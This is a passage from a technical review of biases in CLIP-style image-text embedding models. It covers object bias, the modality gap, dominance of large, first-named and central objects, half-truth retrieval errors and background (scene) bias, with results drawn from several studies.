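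However, a model's object bias, as measured by MOAD, had no clear relation to how accurately it picked the right adjective for a photographed object or the right property of a shoe, especially among models trained on large datasets. Models that recognised objects better also tended to recognise attributes better. A model can give more weight to objects than to colors and still represent colors well enough to tell them apart. Lowering MOAD is therefore not a reliable way to improve attribute recognition. The adjective test is only a rough guide, though, because it accepts one adjective per picture when several may fit.

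### Common words and predictable words

Schrodi and colleagues found that attribute words appear more often than object words in the captions of LAION-2B, a public set of about two billion image-text pairs. This is the opposite of what we would expect if object bias came from captions containing more object words.

One proposed explanation is that the bias depends on how likely a word is to appear in the caption when the thing it names is in the picture. In a hypothetical collection, a million pictures contain something red, and 100,000 of them have "red" in the caption. Bicycles appear in 20,000 pictures, and 15,000 of those have "bicycle" in the caption. "Red" is the more common word, but a picture of something red has a 10% chance of having "red" in its caption, while a picture of a bicycle has a 75% chance of having "bicycle" in its caption, so the image encoder gains more by representing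 the bicycle.

To test this, they generated images of handwritten digits, so that they knew everything each picture contained. The digits varied in color, size and stroke thickness, and in whether the strokes were swollen or broken. Each caption was a string of words such as "5-large-yellow". The digit represented the object, and the other five factors were its attributes. For each of five small CLIP models, they chose one factor to appear in every caption and added one other factor at random. Each model became biased towards the factor that its captions always mentioned, whether or not that was the digit. The bias was stronger in the image encoder than in the text encoder, as the explanation predicts.

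A second experiment separated the effect of how predictable a word is from the effect of how common it is. In one version, each digit word and each attribute word appeared in 10% of the captions, but every caption still named its digit. When every caption instead named all six factors, MOAD fell from 0.41 to 0.14 with embeddings of 12 numbers, and from 0.34 to 0.22 with embeddings of 18 numbers.

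So fuller captions reduced the bias but didn't remove it. One possible reason is that the digit was still more useful for identifying the right caption. Recognising a digit rules out about nine in ten of the other captions in a batch, while recognising swollen strokes rules out only half.

The digits give strong evidence that caption content can cause this kind of bias, but the evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Schrodi and colleagues also trained three models on CC12M, a web dataset of about 12 million pairs, using full captions, a random half of each caption or a random quarter. But they used these runs to test the modality gap, not object bias, though they believe both have the same cause.

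### The modality gap and its disputed origin

The modality gap is the separation of image and text embeddings into different regions of the shared space. Because of this gap, a picture of a bicycle is usually closer to an unrelated picture than to its own caption. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) measured the distance between the average text and image embeddings in 23 pairings of a CLIP or SigLIP model with a dataset. A single direction in the space accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance.

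Training pulls each picture towards its own caption, but it can still leave a gap between pictures and captions. The softmax loss depends only on differences between scores, so training doesn't have to close a gap that lowers all of them equally. This doesn't explain why the gap exists.

Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, trace the modality gap to the start of training. Before training, the two encoders place their outputs in two small clusters far apart. They show that the first training steps shrink each cluster along the line between them. Once all pictures share one value along that line and all texts share another, further training under their assumptions aligns the pairs in every other direction but leaves the gap unchanged.

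Schrodi and colleagues object that a gap also appears when training starts without one. They trained two image encoders with identical starting weights on 2,048 COCO photographs, giving both encoders the same photograph as a true pair. After training, the two average embeddings were 0.058 apart, compared with 0.265 when one encoder received a cropped version half of the time. In the CC12M runs, full captions gave a smaller gap and better retrieval than shortened ones. With fully captioned digits, training even closed a large initial gap.

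Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, attribute the modality gap to the loss itself. They also gave two image encoders identical starting weights, and trained them on two altered versions of each handwritten digit. The distance between the averages was 0.75 at a temperature of 0.01, where CLIP's training ends, and 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09.

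These last two explanations are related. Mager and colleagues applied rotation, cropping and blurring noise to each version separately, so neither version fully determined the other, just as a picture does not determine its caption. Some mistakes are then unavoidable, and a low temperature increases the loss they cause. Moving the scores closer together reduces that loss without changing their order. At CLIP's lowest temperature, halving a false text's lead over the true one from 0.10 to 0.05 also halves the loss. A gap between picture and text embeddings brings the scores closer together because all embeddings have length 1, so the part that separates pictures from texts leaves less room for differences among the pictures. Consistent with this, when Schrodi and colleagues continued training a model on shortened captions, the gap grew more if they froze the temperature, which prevented the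 model from using it to adjust its scores.

A fourth account, from *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025), is harder to reconcile with the others. Yi and colleagues prove that at the lowest possible loss the gap disappears even if the embeddings of each kind are confined to a cone, but remains if picture and text embeddings each fill only part of the space and those parts differ. Chowers and colleagues reply with small simulations in which the embeddings start out equally spread in all directions and a gap forms anyway. The two results are compatible in principle, since Yi and colleagues analyse the minimum of the loss and training can stop short of it, but they lead to different conclusions about the cause. The controlled experiments support the claim that information imbalance enlarges the gap, but they do not show that it is the only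 cause.

### When the gap changes a ranking

The gap has a much smaller effect on image search than its size suggests. Let t be the embedding of a text query, xᵢ the embedding of picture i, and c a fixed vector added to every picture. The new score is

t · (xᵢ + c) = t · xᵢ + t · c

The last term is the same for every picture, so it raises or lowers all scores by the same amount. Shifting all the image embeddings together towards or away from the text embeddings therefore cannot change the ranking.

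This holds for the dot product before renormalisation, the step that scales the shifted embeddings back to length 1. Adding c can lengthen some embeddings more than others, and renormalisation then divides their scores by different amounts. Suppose the query is (1, 0), picture A is (0.8, 0.6) and picture B is (0.6, −0.8).

| | Original score | Score after adding (0, 0.8) | New length | Score after renormalisation |
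|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| Picture B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Picture B now ranks first. The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if the added vector is at right angles to all the differences between pictures, because every length then changes equally. In real models the gap is nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to them.

Shifting the query can change the ranking even without renormalisation, because adding d to t changes each picture's score by d · xᵢ, which varies from picture to picture. This explains why the average of Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10 fell by 0.069 when Sharma and Saxena subtracted fixed offsets. Shifting the candidates alone could not have caused that drop. When they instead removed the gap direction from every embedding and renormalised, the average fell from 0.851 to 0.707.

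Closing the gap during training doesn't seem to help much with ordinary image search either. Mager and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO with a loss that also treats some pictures as false matches for other pictures, and some texts as false matches for other texts. The distance between the average image and text embeddings was 0.12, compared with 0.88 under the usual loss, but text-to-image Recall@1 was 75.5% with both losses. Chowers and colleagues found, however, that with a smaller gap, the nearest match changes less often when noise disturbs the embeddings, including rounding errors from storing them in fewer bits.

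The gap matters far more when a search ranks pictures and texts together. The term t · c then applies only to the pictures, so it can move every picture below every text. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the query "Mountain Fuji", for which CLIP ranks the unrelated sentence "this is a great paper" above a photograph of the mountain.

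One test of this effect replaced text documents with screenshots of the same text. It used NDCG@10, which rates the first ten results from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant items near the top. CLIP scored 0.22 when all documents were text and 0.36 when all were screenshots, but only 0.02 when 99% were screenshots, because the few remaining texts ranked above the relevant screenshots. Subtracting the average image embedding from each image's embedding, and the average text embedding from each text's, raised NDCG@10 by up to 26 percentage points on a benchmark of mixed collections.

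A shop that indexes photographs together with written product descriptions therefore has reason to correct the gap. When the pool contains only photographs, the gap does not explain why one ranks above another. The weight the image encoder gives to different contents matters much more.

### Searching for a time of day or a number of people

Ordinary COCO captions are a poor test of those weights because most of them name the main object. Li, Gao and Du (2025), in *Highlighting What Matters*, built COCO-Facet, a benchmark of 9,112 queries in eight categories. Each query specifies one feature, as in "Find me an everyday image that shows the scene of the beach," and is paired with one correct photograph and 99 that lack that feature, so a random choice is right 1% of the time.

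Li and colleagues tested 12 models. The table shows Recall@1 for CLIP, SigLIP 2 and MMRet. MMRet, which is built on a multimodal language model, had the best average.

| Category | Queries | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | MMRet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 763 | 91.5% | 94.9% | 97.2% |
| Scenes | 172 | 55.2% | 54.1% | 72.1% |
| Objects | 3,849 | 54.0% | 66.2% | 76.0% |
| Gestures of people | 1,176 | 6.8% | 11.2% | 24.1% |
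| Time of day | 760 | 4.5% | 3.6% | 8.4% |
| Weather | 694 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| Count of people | 570 | 3.5% | 4.9% | 29.8% |
| Materials | 1,128 | 3.5% | 3.4% | 10.0% |

CLIP ranks the right photograph first for 81% of full COCO captions. With pools of the same size, it does so for 54% of object queries and fewer than 5% of queries about counts, materials, weather or time of day. These failures fit the second kind of visual bias, neglecting something the query asked about.

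The results for time of day stand out. Of the 760 queries, 588 ask for a daytime photograph, and the 99 wrong candidates are meant to show other times. People can usually see this difference at a glance, which may be why they seldom write it down. Li and colleagues suggest the same cause, known as reporting bias. Someone who uploads a picture of a street at noon has little reason to mention that it is day.

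Scenes also fit the explanation based on captions. Beaches and kitchens are not objects in the usual sense, but captions often mention them, and CLIP finds them about as reliably as it finds objects. The number of scene queries is small, but this suggests that "object bias" is partly a bias towards whatever people tend to write about.

The image encoder may not cause all of the low scores, because a model may also misread a request such as "0 people". Li and colleagues tested whether the unusual wording lowered scores by replacing "Find me an everyday image" with "A photo". CLIP's Recall@1 for counts rose from 3.5% to 8.4%, but its average over all queries barely changed, from 33.7% to 33.8%. The test also has some label errors, since COCO's annotators may have missed small objects and animals.

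Newer models have improved unevenly. SigLIP 2 beats CLIP by 12 points on objects but is slightly worse on time of day. MMRet, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers compared with CLIP's 768, is much better than CLIP at counting people but no better at weather. In the survey of 98 models, by contrast, progress on objects and attributes went together, but those attributes described a single object in the picture, while weather and time of day belong to the whole scene. Some models find the missing information far more often when they receive a question about it along with the picture, so the pictures do contain it.

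Some objects also count for more than others. CLIP finds the right animal far more often than the right object, and many objects in COCO are small and appear in crowded pictures. In one failure that Li and colleagues show, pictures dominated by a motorcycle or a train ranked above the correct photograph, which had a car in the background.

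## Which object wins when a picture holds several?

When a photograph shows several objects, the largest usually has the most influence on the image's embedding. *CLIP Under the Microscope* (Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) measured this with ComCO, a set of about 190,000 computer-rendered scenes. Each scene contains two to five objects drawn from 72 kinds, such as a bicycle, a zebra or a toaster. One object is larger than the rest, and its position varies between scenes so that an effect of position is not mistaken for an effect of size.

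One test compared the embedding of a four-object scene with the embeddings of pictures that each show a single object, and recorded which object was closest. If size made no difference, each of the four would be closest about 25% of the time.

| Model | Pictures | Largest object wins | Each of the other three wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | ComCO | 65.2% | 17.4%, 8.7%, 8.7% |
| CLIP trained on LAION | ComCO | 85.5% | 6.4%, 5.5%, 2.7% |
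| SigLIP | ComCO | 77.7% | 10.1%, 6.4%, 5.9% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | COCO photographs | 43.0% | 28.8%, 17.1%, 11.0% |
| CLIP trained on LAION | COCO photographs | 39.4% | 28.5%, 17.7%, 14.4% |

The largest object clearly wins more than its share, but the gap between 65% and 85% is not good evidence that one model is more biased than the other. The top row may come from a very small sample, since its percentages would fit 15, 4, 2 and 2 wins out of 23, and an appendix lists 68% and 85% for two sizes of OpenAI's model. The shares also add up to 100%, so they apparently leave out cases where the closest picture showed something not in the scene.

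The effect is weaker in COCO photographs, where the objects probably differ less in size. Abbasi and colleagues also compared these photographs with the names of the objects, which is closer to what a search engine does. In that test, the largest object won 51.5% of the time with OpenAI's model and 45.5% with the LAION model.

Smaller objects do leave a trace in the embedding. Abbasi and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier to name an object from the embedding. With the larger OpenAI model, it named the large object in two-object scenes in 99.8% of cases and the small one in 41.3%. Random guessing among the 72 kinds of object would be right 1.4% of the time. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports a similar test on rendered scenes of simple shapes, in which classifiers had to recover each object's attributes. Their accuracy fell from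 about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. A trained classifier can detect these traces, but a search engine uses only cosine similarity, which a weak trace changes little.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, show how much less accurate CLIP can be when real photographs contain several objects. They scored COCO photographs for 80 kinds of object and measured accuracy by mean average precision, which is high when the photographs that contain an object rank above those that do not. CLIP reached 36.9%, and a conventional network trained on COCO's labels reached 78.5%. Based on how often CLIP's top choice was right, they estimate that it would reach 65.8% if it handled several objects normally.

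Some of that shortfall comes from their scoring method. It applies a softmax over the 80 names, so a high score for "bus" lowers the score for "bicycle" in the same photograph. A search engine does not make queries compete in this way. But Chen and colleagues also found that CLIP responds more strongly to small objects when given random crops of a photograph, because the objects then fill more of the picture. This fits the results from ComCO.

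### From patches to one embedding

The design of the Vision Transformer is a likely explanation. The network cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. It adds one more vector, the class token, which collects information from the patches through attention. The token's final state becomes the picture's embedding.

An object that covers a quarter of the picture occupies 64 patches, and one that covers 1% occupies two or three. In a single attention step, the share of the class token's attention that an object receives is

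share = Σ exp(aⱼ) over the object's patches / Σ exp(aₖ) over everything the token attends to

where aⱼ is the relevance that the network calculates for patch j. If all patches are equally relevant, the large object gets 25 times as much attention as the small one. For the small object to get the same total, each of its patches would need a relevance about 3.2 higher, since exp(3.2) is roughly 25. A real network has many such steps, and the patches also exchange information with each other.

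Abbasi and colleagues added up the class token's attention in 8,000 scenes with one large and two small objects, and the large object received more. A network could learn to compensate, but training does little to encourage this because captions tend to mention prominent objects and omit the rest.

As a simplified example of how this affects ranking, suppose the embeddings of "bicycle", "dog" and "bench" were at right angles to each other, and a picture's embedding were their average, weighted by area. A picture with a bicycle at 60%, a dog at 30% and a bench at 10% would have the embedding (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which has length 0.68. Its cosine similarity would be 0.88 with "bicycle", 0.44 with "dog" and 0.15 with "bench", while a picture of only a bench would score 1 with "bench".

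Adding objects to a picture lowers its score with each one, even when all the objects are the same size. In this example, a picture with n equal objects scores 1/√n with each of them, which is 0.71 for two, 0.5 for four and 0.35 for eight. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports a similar decline in CLIP. As a picture gains objects, its embedding moves away from the text label of each one, and beyond six to eight objects, random noise is about as close to those labels as the picture is. Li and colleagues similarly suggest, based on the errors in their COCO-Facet test, that retrieval may favor simple pictures with a few prominent elements over complex ones.

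For the query "a bicycle", many people would also prefer the picture in which the bicycle is large. The bias toward large objects does more harm when someone is looking for a detail, such as a bench in the background of a busy square, because a picture of something that merely resembles a bench may rank above the picture of the square.

### The first object in the query

The text encoder favors whichever object the caption names first. Abbasi and colleagues repeated their test with captions that joined four objects with "and", comparing each caption with the names of single objects. With OpenAI's model, the first object won 50.3% of the time and the last 6.8%. With the LAION model, the figures were 64.0% and 3.8%. The preference in OpenAI's model was much weaker with COCO captions, where the first object won 35.2% of the time and each of the others between 20% and 22%.

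Word order can therefore affect which caption a model matches to a picture. In a second experiment, a model had to choose between a correct caption and one that named an absent object. When the correct caption began with the largest object and the wrong one began with the absent object, OpenAI's model was right in 99.6% of cases on ComCO. When those objects came last in their captions, it was right in 52.2%, barely above chance. On COCO photographs, with captions that GPT-4o had rewritten, the same change reduced accuracy from 63.5% to 26.4%, so the model usually chose the wrong caption when those objects came last.

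Abbasi and colleagues believe that this preference originates in the image encoder. If that encoder favors large objects, and captions tend to name large objects first, then contrastive training will teach the text encoder to favor the first object named. To check whether captions do tend to name large objects first, they took 200,000 image-text pairs from LAION, used a language model to list the objects in each caption, and measured each object's area with a segmentation tool. The largest object usually came early in the caption, and COCO captions follow the same pattern.

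They also found that the preference for the first object grew as a model trained on LAION progressed from 2 billion to 10 billion samples. And two encoders trained only on text, Sentence-BERT and SimCSE, behaved differently from CLIP:

| Text encoder | First object wins | Last object wins |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56.3% | 7.5% |
| Sentence-BERT | 29.0% | 33.6% |
| SimCSE | 27.6% | 34.8% |

Two text-only models are too few to show that training with pictures is the cause. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (Wu and Albreiki, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which text-only models also gave most weight to the beginning of a text. Earlier researchers attributed this to writers putting the main information first or to software cutting off the ends of long texts.

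Wu and Albreiki also tested the role of caption order by training one version of Long-CLIP, a model for long captions, on ordinary captions and another on captions with their sentences shuffled. They then kept one part of each test caption, masked the rest, and moved that part to different positions. Moving the opening part from the start to the end lowered Recall@1 from 58.1% in both versions to 27.8% in the ordinary one and 38.2% in the shuffled one. Caption order in training thus seems to explain some of the preference. The rest may also come from caption order, because both versions started from a CLIP model already trained on captions in the usual order.

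The LAION analysis supports a link between caption order and size, but it does not show that the bias passes from one encoder to the other. If captions begin with whatever is easiest to recognise in the picture, a text encoder can improve its matches by giving extra weight to the first words, even if the image encoder is not biased towards large objects. The growth of the bias during training fits this explanation equally well. Abbasi and colleagues did find that the first object in a sentence won more often when it was physically large, such as an airplane, than when it was small, such as an apple. But their list of small objects mistakenly includes the rhinoceros, and the two groups of words differ in more than size.

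One remedy is to embed each object's name separately and combine the results. On ComCO, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's model in the harder matching test from 52.2% to 88.6%. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) reports a case where the same idea failed. Its scenes contain objects such as a "large red rubber sphere" and a "small blue metallic cube". Matching one description at a time was nearly perfect, but merging several into one vector made retrieval much worse than with ordinary CLIP. This is probably because an average does not record which color belongs to which object. The ComCO captions contain only names, so this problem could not arise there.

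### The object in the middle

An object's position in the picture also matters. CLIP's standard preprocessing favors the centre even before the encoder runs, because it scales the picture's shorter side to 224 pixels and keeps only the central square. A 3:2 landscape photograph loses a sixth of its width on each side.

In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a further bias among objects that remain visible after this step. They used 418 photographs from What'sUp, a dataset in which each photograph shows an object on, under, or to the left or right of a table, chair or armchair. Objects on the furniture are on average 6% of the photograph's diagonal from its centre, while objects in the other positions are 19% to 27% away. The model had to choose one of four descriptions of the picture: the object, the furniture, both, or something unrelated. The correct answer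 always named both, as in "a pot and a chair".

All 17 models did worse when the object was away from the centre. SigLIP fell from 97.1% to 69.6%, and one version of EVA02, another CLIP-type model, fell from 89.5% to 33.5%. In one example, CLIP gave a high probability to "a pot and a chair" when both were lined up in the middle, but gave "a chair" the higher probability when the pot stood to one side.

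The objects in What'sUp differ in size and surroundings as well as position, however, and an object under a table may be in shadow. Leaving out the "under" photographs changed the results little, with OpenAI's smaller model losing 30 points instead of 31, but this does not rule out effects from size or surroundings. A cup on a table is also a more common sight than a cup on the floor beside it, so the text encoder's output for both may fit the first arrangement better.

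To isolate the effect of position, Chew and colleagues built GRID. They pasted small pictures of everyday things, clothes and food onto a textured background divided into 7 × 7 cells. Each picture appears at the same size in the central cell and in the outer ring. The table shows accuracy on both tests, using the smallest objects for GRID. ViT-B/32 is a smaller Vision Transformer than ViT-L/14, with patches 32 pixels wide. OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP.

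| Model | What'sUp, centre | What'sUp, off-centre | GRID, centre | GRID, off-centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% | 19.1% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7% | 10.5% | 17.2% | 15.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6% | 46.0% | 35.2% | 31.4% |

The GRID results confirm that position has an effect of its own, but a much smaller one. The four models lose between 2 and 4.5 points on GRID, compared with between 17.5 and 55 on What'sUp. Scores on GRID are low because the objects are tiny, which leaves less room for a drop, but the drop is also smaller in relative terms. OpenCLIP's smaller model loses 12% of its accuracy on GRID and 84% on What'sUp. A gap between centre and edge also persisted when the objects on GRID were larger.

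GRID pictures contain only one object, whereas in What'sUp a large piece of furniture competes with the object for influence on the embedding. Most of the drop may therefore come from a combination of position, size and competition. The same combination will often occur in image search, because people tend to place the main subject in the middle.

Wu and Albreiki's results on images also count against a simple preference for the centre. They divided pictures into seven segments, kept one and replaced the others with a uniform colour. When they left each segment in its original place, the middle one was the most useful for retrieval, as one would expect if photographers put their subjects there. But when they moved a single segment around, CLIP-type models usually did best with it at the beginning or end of the sequence, and SigLIP did best with it at the beginning. In these pictures, too,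 nothing competes with the remaining segment. Blank areas are also very unlike the photographs the models trained on, so the result may be weak evidence about objects at the edges of ordinary pictures.

Both studies find that accuracy depends on an object's position in the image, and Wu and Albreiki attribute at least part of this to training on image-text pairs. They moved segments of ImageNet photographs in the same way and compared two ResNet-50 networks, one trained to assign labels and the other trained as part of CLIP. The CLIP network's accuracy varied clearly with position, while the label-trained network's stayed fairly stable.

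### Where the off-centre object disappears

Chew and colleagues argue that CLIP detects off-centre objects but loses them in pooling, the step that condenses the patches into one embedding. To see what an embedding contains, they used SpLiCE, a method that rebuilds it from the embeddings of words. It looks for weights w, none of them negative, that minimise

‖Cw − x‖² + 2λ Σ wᵢ

Here x is the picture's embedding and each column of C is the text embedding of one word. The first term measures how far the mixture of words is from the picture. The second term, scaled by λ, keeps most weights at zero, so only a few words remain. For a photograph with a dog on a table, "table" had a weight of 0.121 and "dog" 0.034. When the dog was at the edge, "table" rose to 0.145 and no word for a dog was among the top eight.

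The class token in the last layer attended mostly to the table, while the tokens for individual patches still attended to objects near the edges. These attention maps come from selected examples, and a token's attention to a patch does not prove that the token represents what is in that patch. Better evidence comes from changing the attention and measuring the effect.

In the last layer, the class token attends to itself as well as to the patches. Chew and colleagues set its attention to itself to zero and scaled up the rest to sum to 1, which requires no training. On What'sUp, off-centre accuracy rose from 31.9% to 49.2% for OpenAI's smaller model and from 10.5% to 25.2% for OpenCLIP's. Since the change affects only how the last layer combines the tokens, the additional information must already have been in the tokens that layer received.

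The method removes the class token's attention to itself but doesn't change the ratio of attention between objects. Suppose the class token gives 60% of its attention to itself, 30% to the table and 10% to the dog. After the change, the table gets 75% and the dog 25%, so the table still gets three times as much. This may be why the gap between centre and off-centre objects narrowed only slightly, from an average of 36 points to 32 across four models. The gain was only 0.6 points for the larger OpenAI model on off-centre objects, and the same on average on GRID. The method works only for models with a class token. Averaging the patches instead did not work, because CLIP learned its final projection for the class token alone.

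The other fix uses a separate model to detect the objects in a picture and draw red boxes around them before the image encoder runs. It can be used with any encoder, and it raised off-centre accuracy on What'sUp by an average of 7.9 points. The version of EVA02 mentioned above gained 40 points, but OpenAI's smaller model lost 10. OpenAI's larger model gained nothing off-centre and lost 6.6 points at the centre. On GRID, the boxes lowered off-centre accuracy for all four models tested and widened the gap from 3.5 to 4.8 points. The objects in GRID are so small that the boxes may obscure more than they reveal, though Chew and colleagues did not test this.

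An image search service could apply either fix when indexing its collection, since neither depends on the query. Chew and colleagues tested the fixes only on choosing between answers for a single picture, so it is unknown whether they would improve search.

### When a wrong detail raises the score

If a few prominent elements dominate the similarity score, a text can score well even when part of it is false. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, tested this by adding one plausible but wrong detail to a correct description. For a picture of a dog with no skateboard, "a dog" might become "a dog on a skateboard", which should score lower. They used language models to generate the wrong details and checked by hand that each one was false.

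In 509 comparisons with COCO photographs, CLIP gave the correct short text the higher score only 34.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further with scrambled captions as hard negatives, did better, and so did CS-CLIP, which Kargi and colleagues trained for this purpose.

| Wrong addition | CLIP | NegCLIP | CS-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
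| An object or attribute | 40.2% | 62.2% | 73.6% |
| A relation between objects | 27.8% | 45.5% | 79.2% |
| All | 34.0% | 53.8% | 76.4% |

CLIP also did poorly in other versions of the test, scoring 28.6% when a different language model wrote the wrong details and 36.1% on photographs from the web. This may be partly because CLIP trained on captions, so a fuller description may score higher than a bare noun simply because it looks more like a caption. Kargi and colleagues checked their own model, CS-CLIP, for the opposite bias, a preference for short texts. They counted how often a model ranked the text with a correct addition above the short text and the text with a wrong addition below it. CS-CLIP did so in 58.2% of cases and CLIP in 18.9%.

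The test also differs from a search, because it compares two texts for one picture, while a search compares many pictures for one text. A general preference for longer texts would therefore not change a search ranking. If adding "on a skateboard" to the query slightly raises the score of a dog without a skateboard and greatly raises that of a dog with one, the right picture still comes first. The half-truths are a more direct problem for a program that accepts any picture above a fixed score, because a false detail in the text can lift a picture over the threshold. They also matter when no picture in the pool fits the whole query, since a picture can score high even if part of the query is false.

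To train CS-CLIP, Kargi and colleagues split COCO captions into objects and relations and paired each with a slightly altered false version, such as "white horse" for "brown horse". The model learned to score the true version higher. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the false versions, since without them accuracy was 47.7%. The training also lowered average zero-shot classification accuracy from 63.6% to 59.9%.

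CS-CLIP scored 76.4% on the half-truths, while a CLIP model with plain additional training on COCO scored 43.8%. Yet in ordinary retrieval, their average Recall@1 differed by no more than 0.1 points, both for finding images from text and for finding text from images. The standard retrieval tests seem to depend very little on whether a model can reject a false detail.

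## How much does the background change the score of an object?

Photographs of polar bears usually show snow or ice too, so contrastive training can make snow count as evidence for the words "polar bear". This is scene bias, the influence of the background on an object's score.

A scene is a useful clue if it appears with the object much more often than chance would predict. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, measure this with pointwise mutual information:

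PMI(x, z) = log [p(x, z) / (p(x) × p(z))]

Here p(x) is the share of pictures that show object x, p(z) the share that show scene z, and p(x, z) the share that show both. Suppose one picture in 10,000 shows a polar bear, one in 100 shows snow, and 80% of the polar bear pictures show snow. The ratio is 0.00008 / 0.000001 = 80, and the PMI is log 80, or about 4.4. It would be 0 if bears and snow occurred independently. According to Peng and colleagues' analysis of the loss, training ties a scene most strongly to the names of objects that often appear in it.

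Few researchers doubt that CLIP has some scene bias. They disagree about how much of its error the bias explains.

### Polar bears on grass

CLIP had a reputation for handling unusual pictures well because it did much better than ImageNet-trained networks on altered versions of ImageNet. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that those tests targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained networks, so they built a test called CounterAnimal to look for CLIP's weaknesses.

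Wang and colleagues collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed poor photographs by hand, including those in which the animal did not fill most of the picture, and labelled the backgrounds of the rest. They then used a small CLIP model to classify the photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy for it varied by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal kept, they put photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy in an "easy" group and those with the background that gave the lowest in a "hard" group. The test has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

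The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard group:

| Image encoder | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (selected the photographs) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
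| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

Larger models lost less accuracy when the background changed. Training ViT-B/16 on five times as much LAION data made little difference to the drop, and OpenAI's 400 million pairs gave a smaller drop than LAION's two billion. Filtering the training data more strictly helped more than adding data. Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusions after allowing for differences in overall accuracy, which matter because a more accurate model has less room for a drop.

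OpenAI's ViT-L/14 still ranked the right name among its first five for 96.1% of the easy photographs and 93.2% of the hard ones, so the name often ranked only a few places lower in the hard group.

### A test built from one model's failures

The selection guarantees a gap for the model used to make it, so that model's drop is a poor estimate of how much backgrounds matter in general. The drops of the other models are more informative. Some of the selected differences did not carry over to other models. A ViT-B/16 trained on the same data recognised 75.7% of beavers in water, supposedly the easy background, and 85.0% on grass. The selection also depended on the wording of the query, "A photo of" followed by the animal's name. When Wang and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 80 differently worded queries, the drop for the model used in the selection shrank from 30.2 points to 23.5.

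How the photographs were selected matters most when comparing CLIP with ImageNet-trained networks. The ImageNet networks had smaller drops than CLIP models of similar size, which seemed to contradict CLIP's reputation for robustness. But Wang and colleagues also built a second version of the test, in which a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet selected the photographs.

| Model | Drop when CLIP selected | Drop when the ImageNet network selected |
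|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |

Each kind of model looks worse on the photographs that its own kind selected. CounterAnimal therefore cannot be used to determine whether CLIP depends more on backgrounds than ImageNet-trained networks do, but it does show that the two kinds of training lead to different weaknesses. The drop for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 is almost the same whichever model selected the photographs, so its figure of about 17 points is more credible than the 30-point drop at the top of the first table.

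To test whether contrastive training protects against misleading backgrounds, Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's ViT-B/16 further on nine kinds of object, each of which appeared on its own background color 80% of the time. The model then recognised 97.9% of new objects on their usual colors but only 21.0% when the colors were switched. Before this training, it had scored 73.1% and 71.2%. Ordinary training on labels led to a score of 1.3% on the switched colors, and contrastive training with captions that named both the object and the background color led to 1.7%. More detailed captions had reduced object bias in the experiments with handwritten digits, but here they did not stop the model from using the background.

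### Is it the background that differs?

Photographs of the same kind of animal on two backgrounds can differ in more than the background. An Arctic fox is white in winter and brown or grey in summer, so its coat tends to look quite different in photographs on snow and on grass. The selecting model recognised 67.5% of Arctic foxes on snow and 26.1% on grass. A flamingo photographed against the sky is probably flying, and one in water is probably standing.

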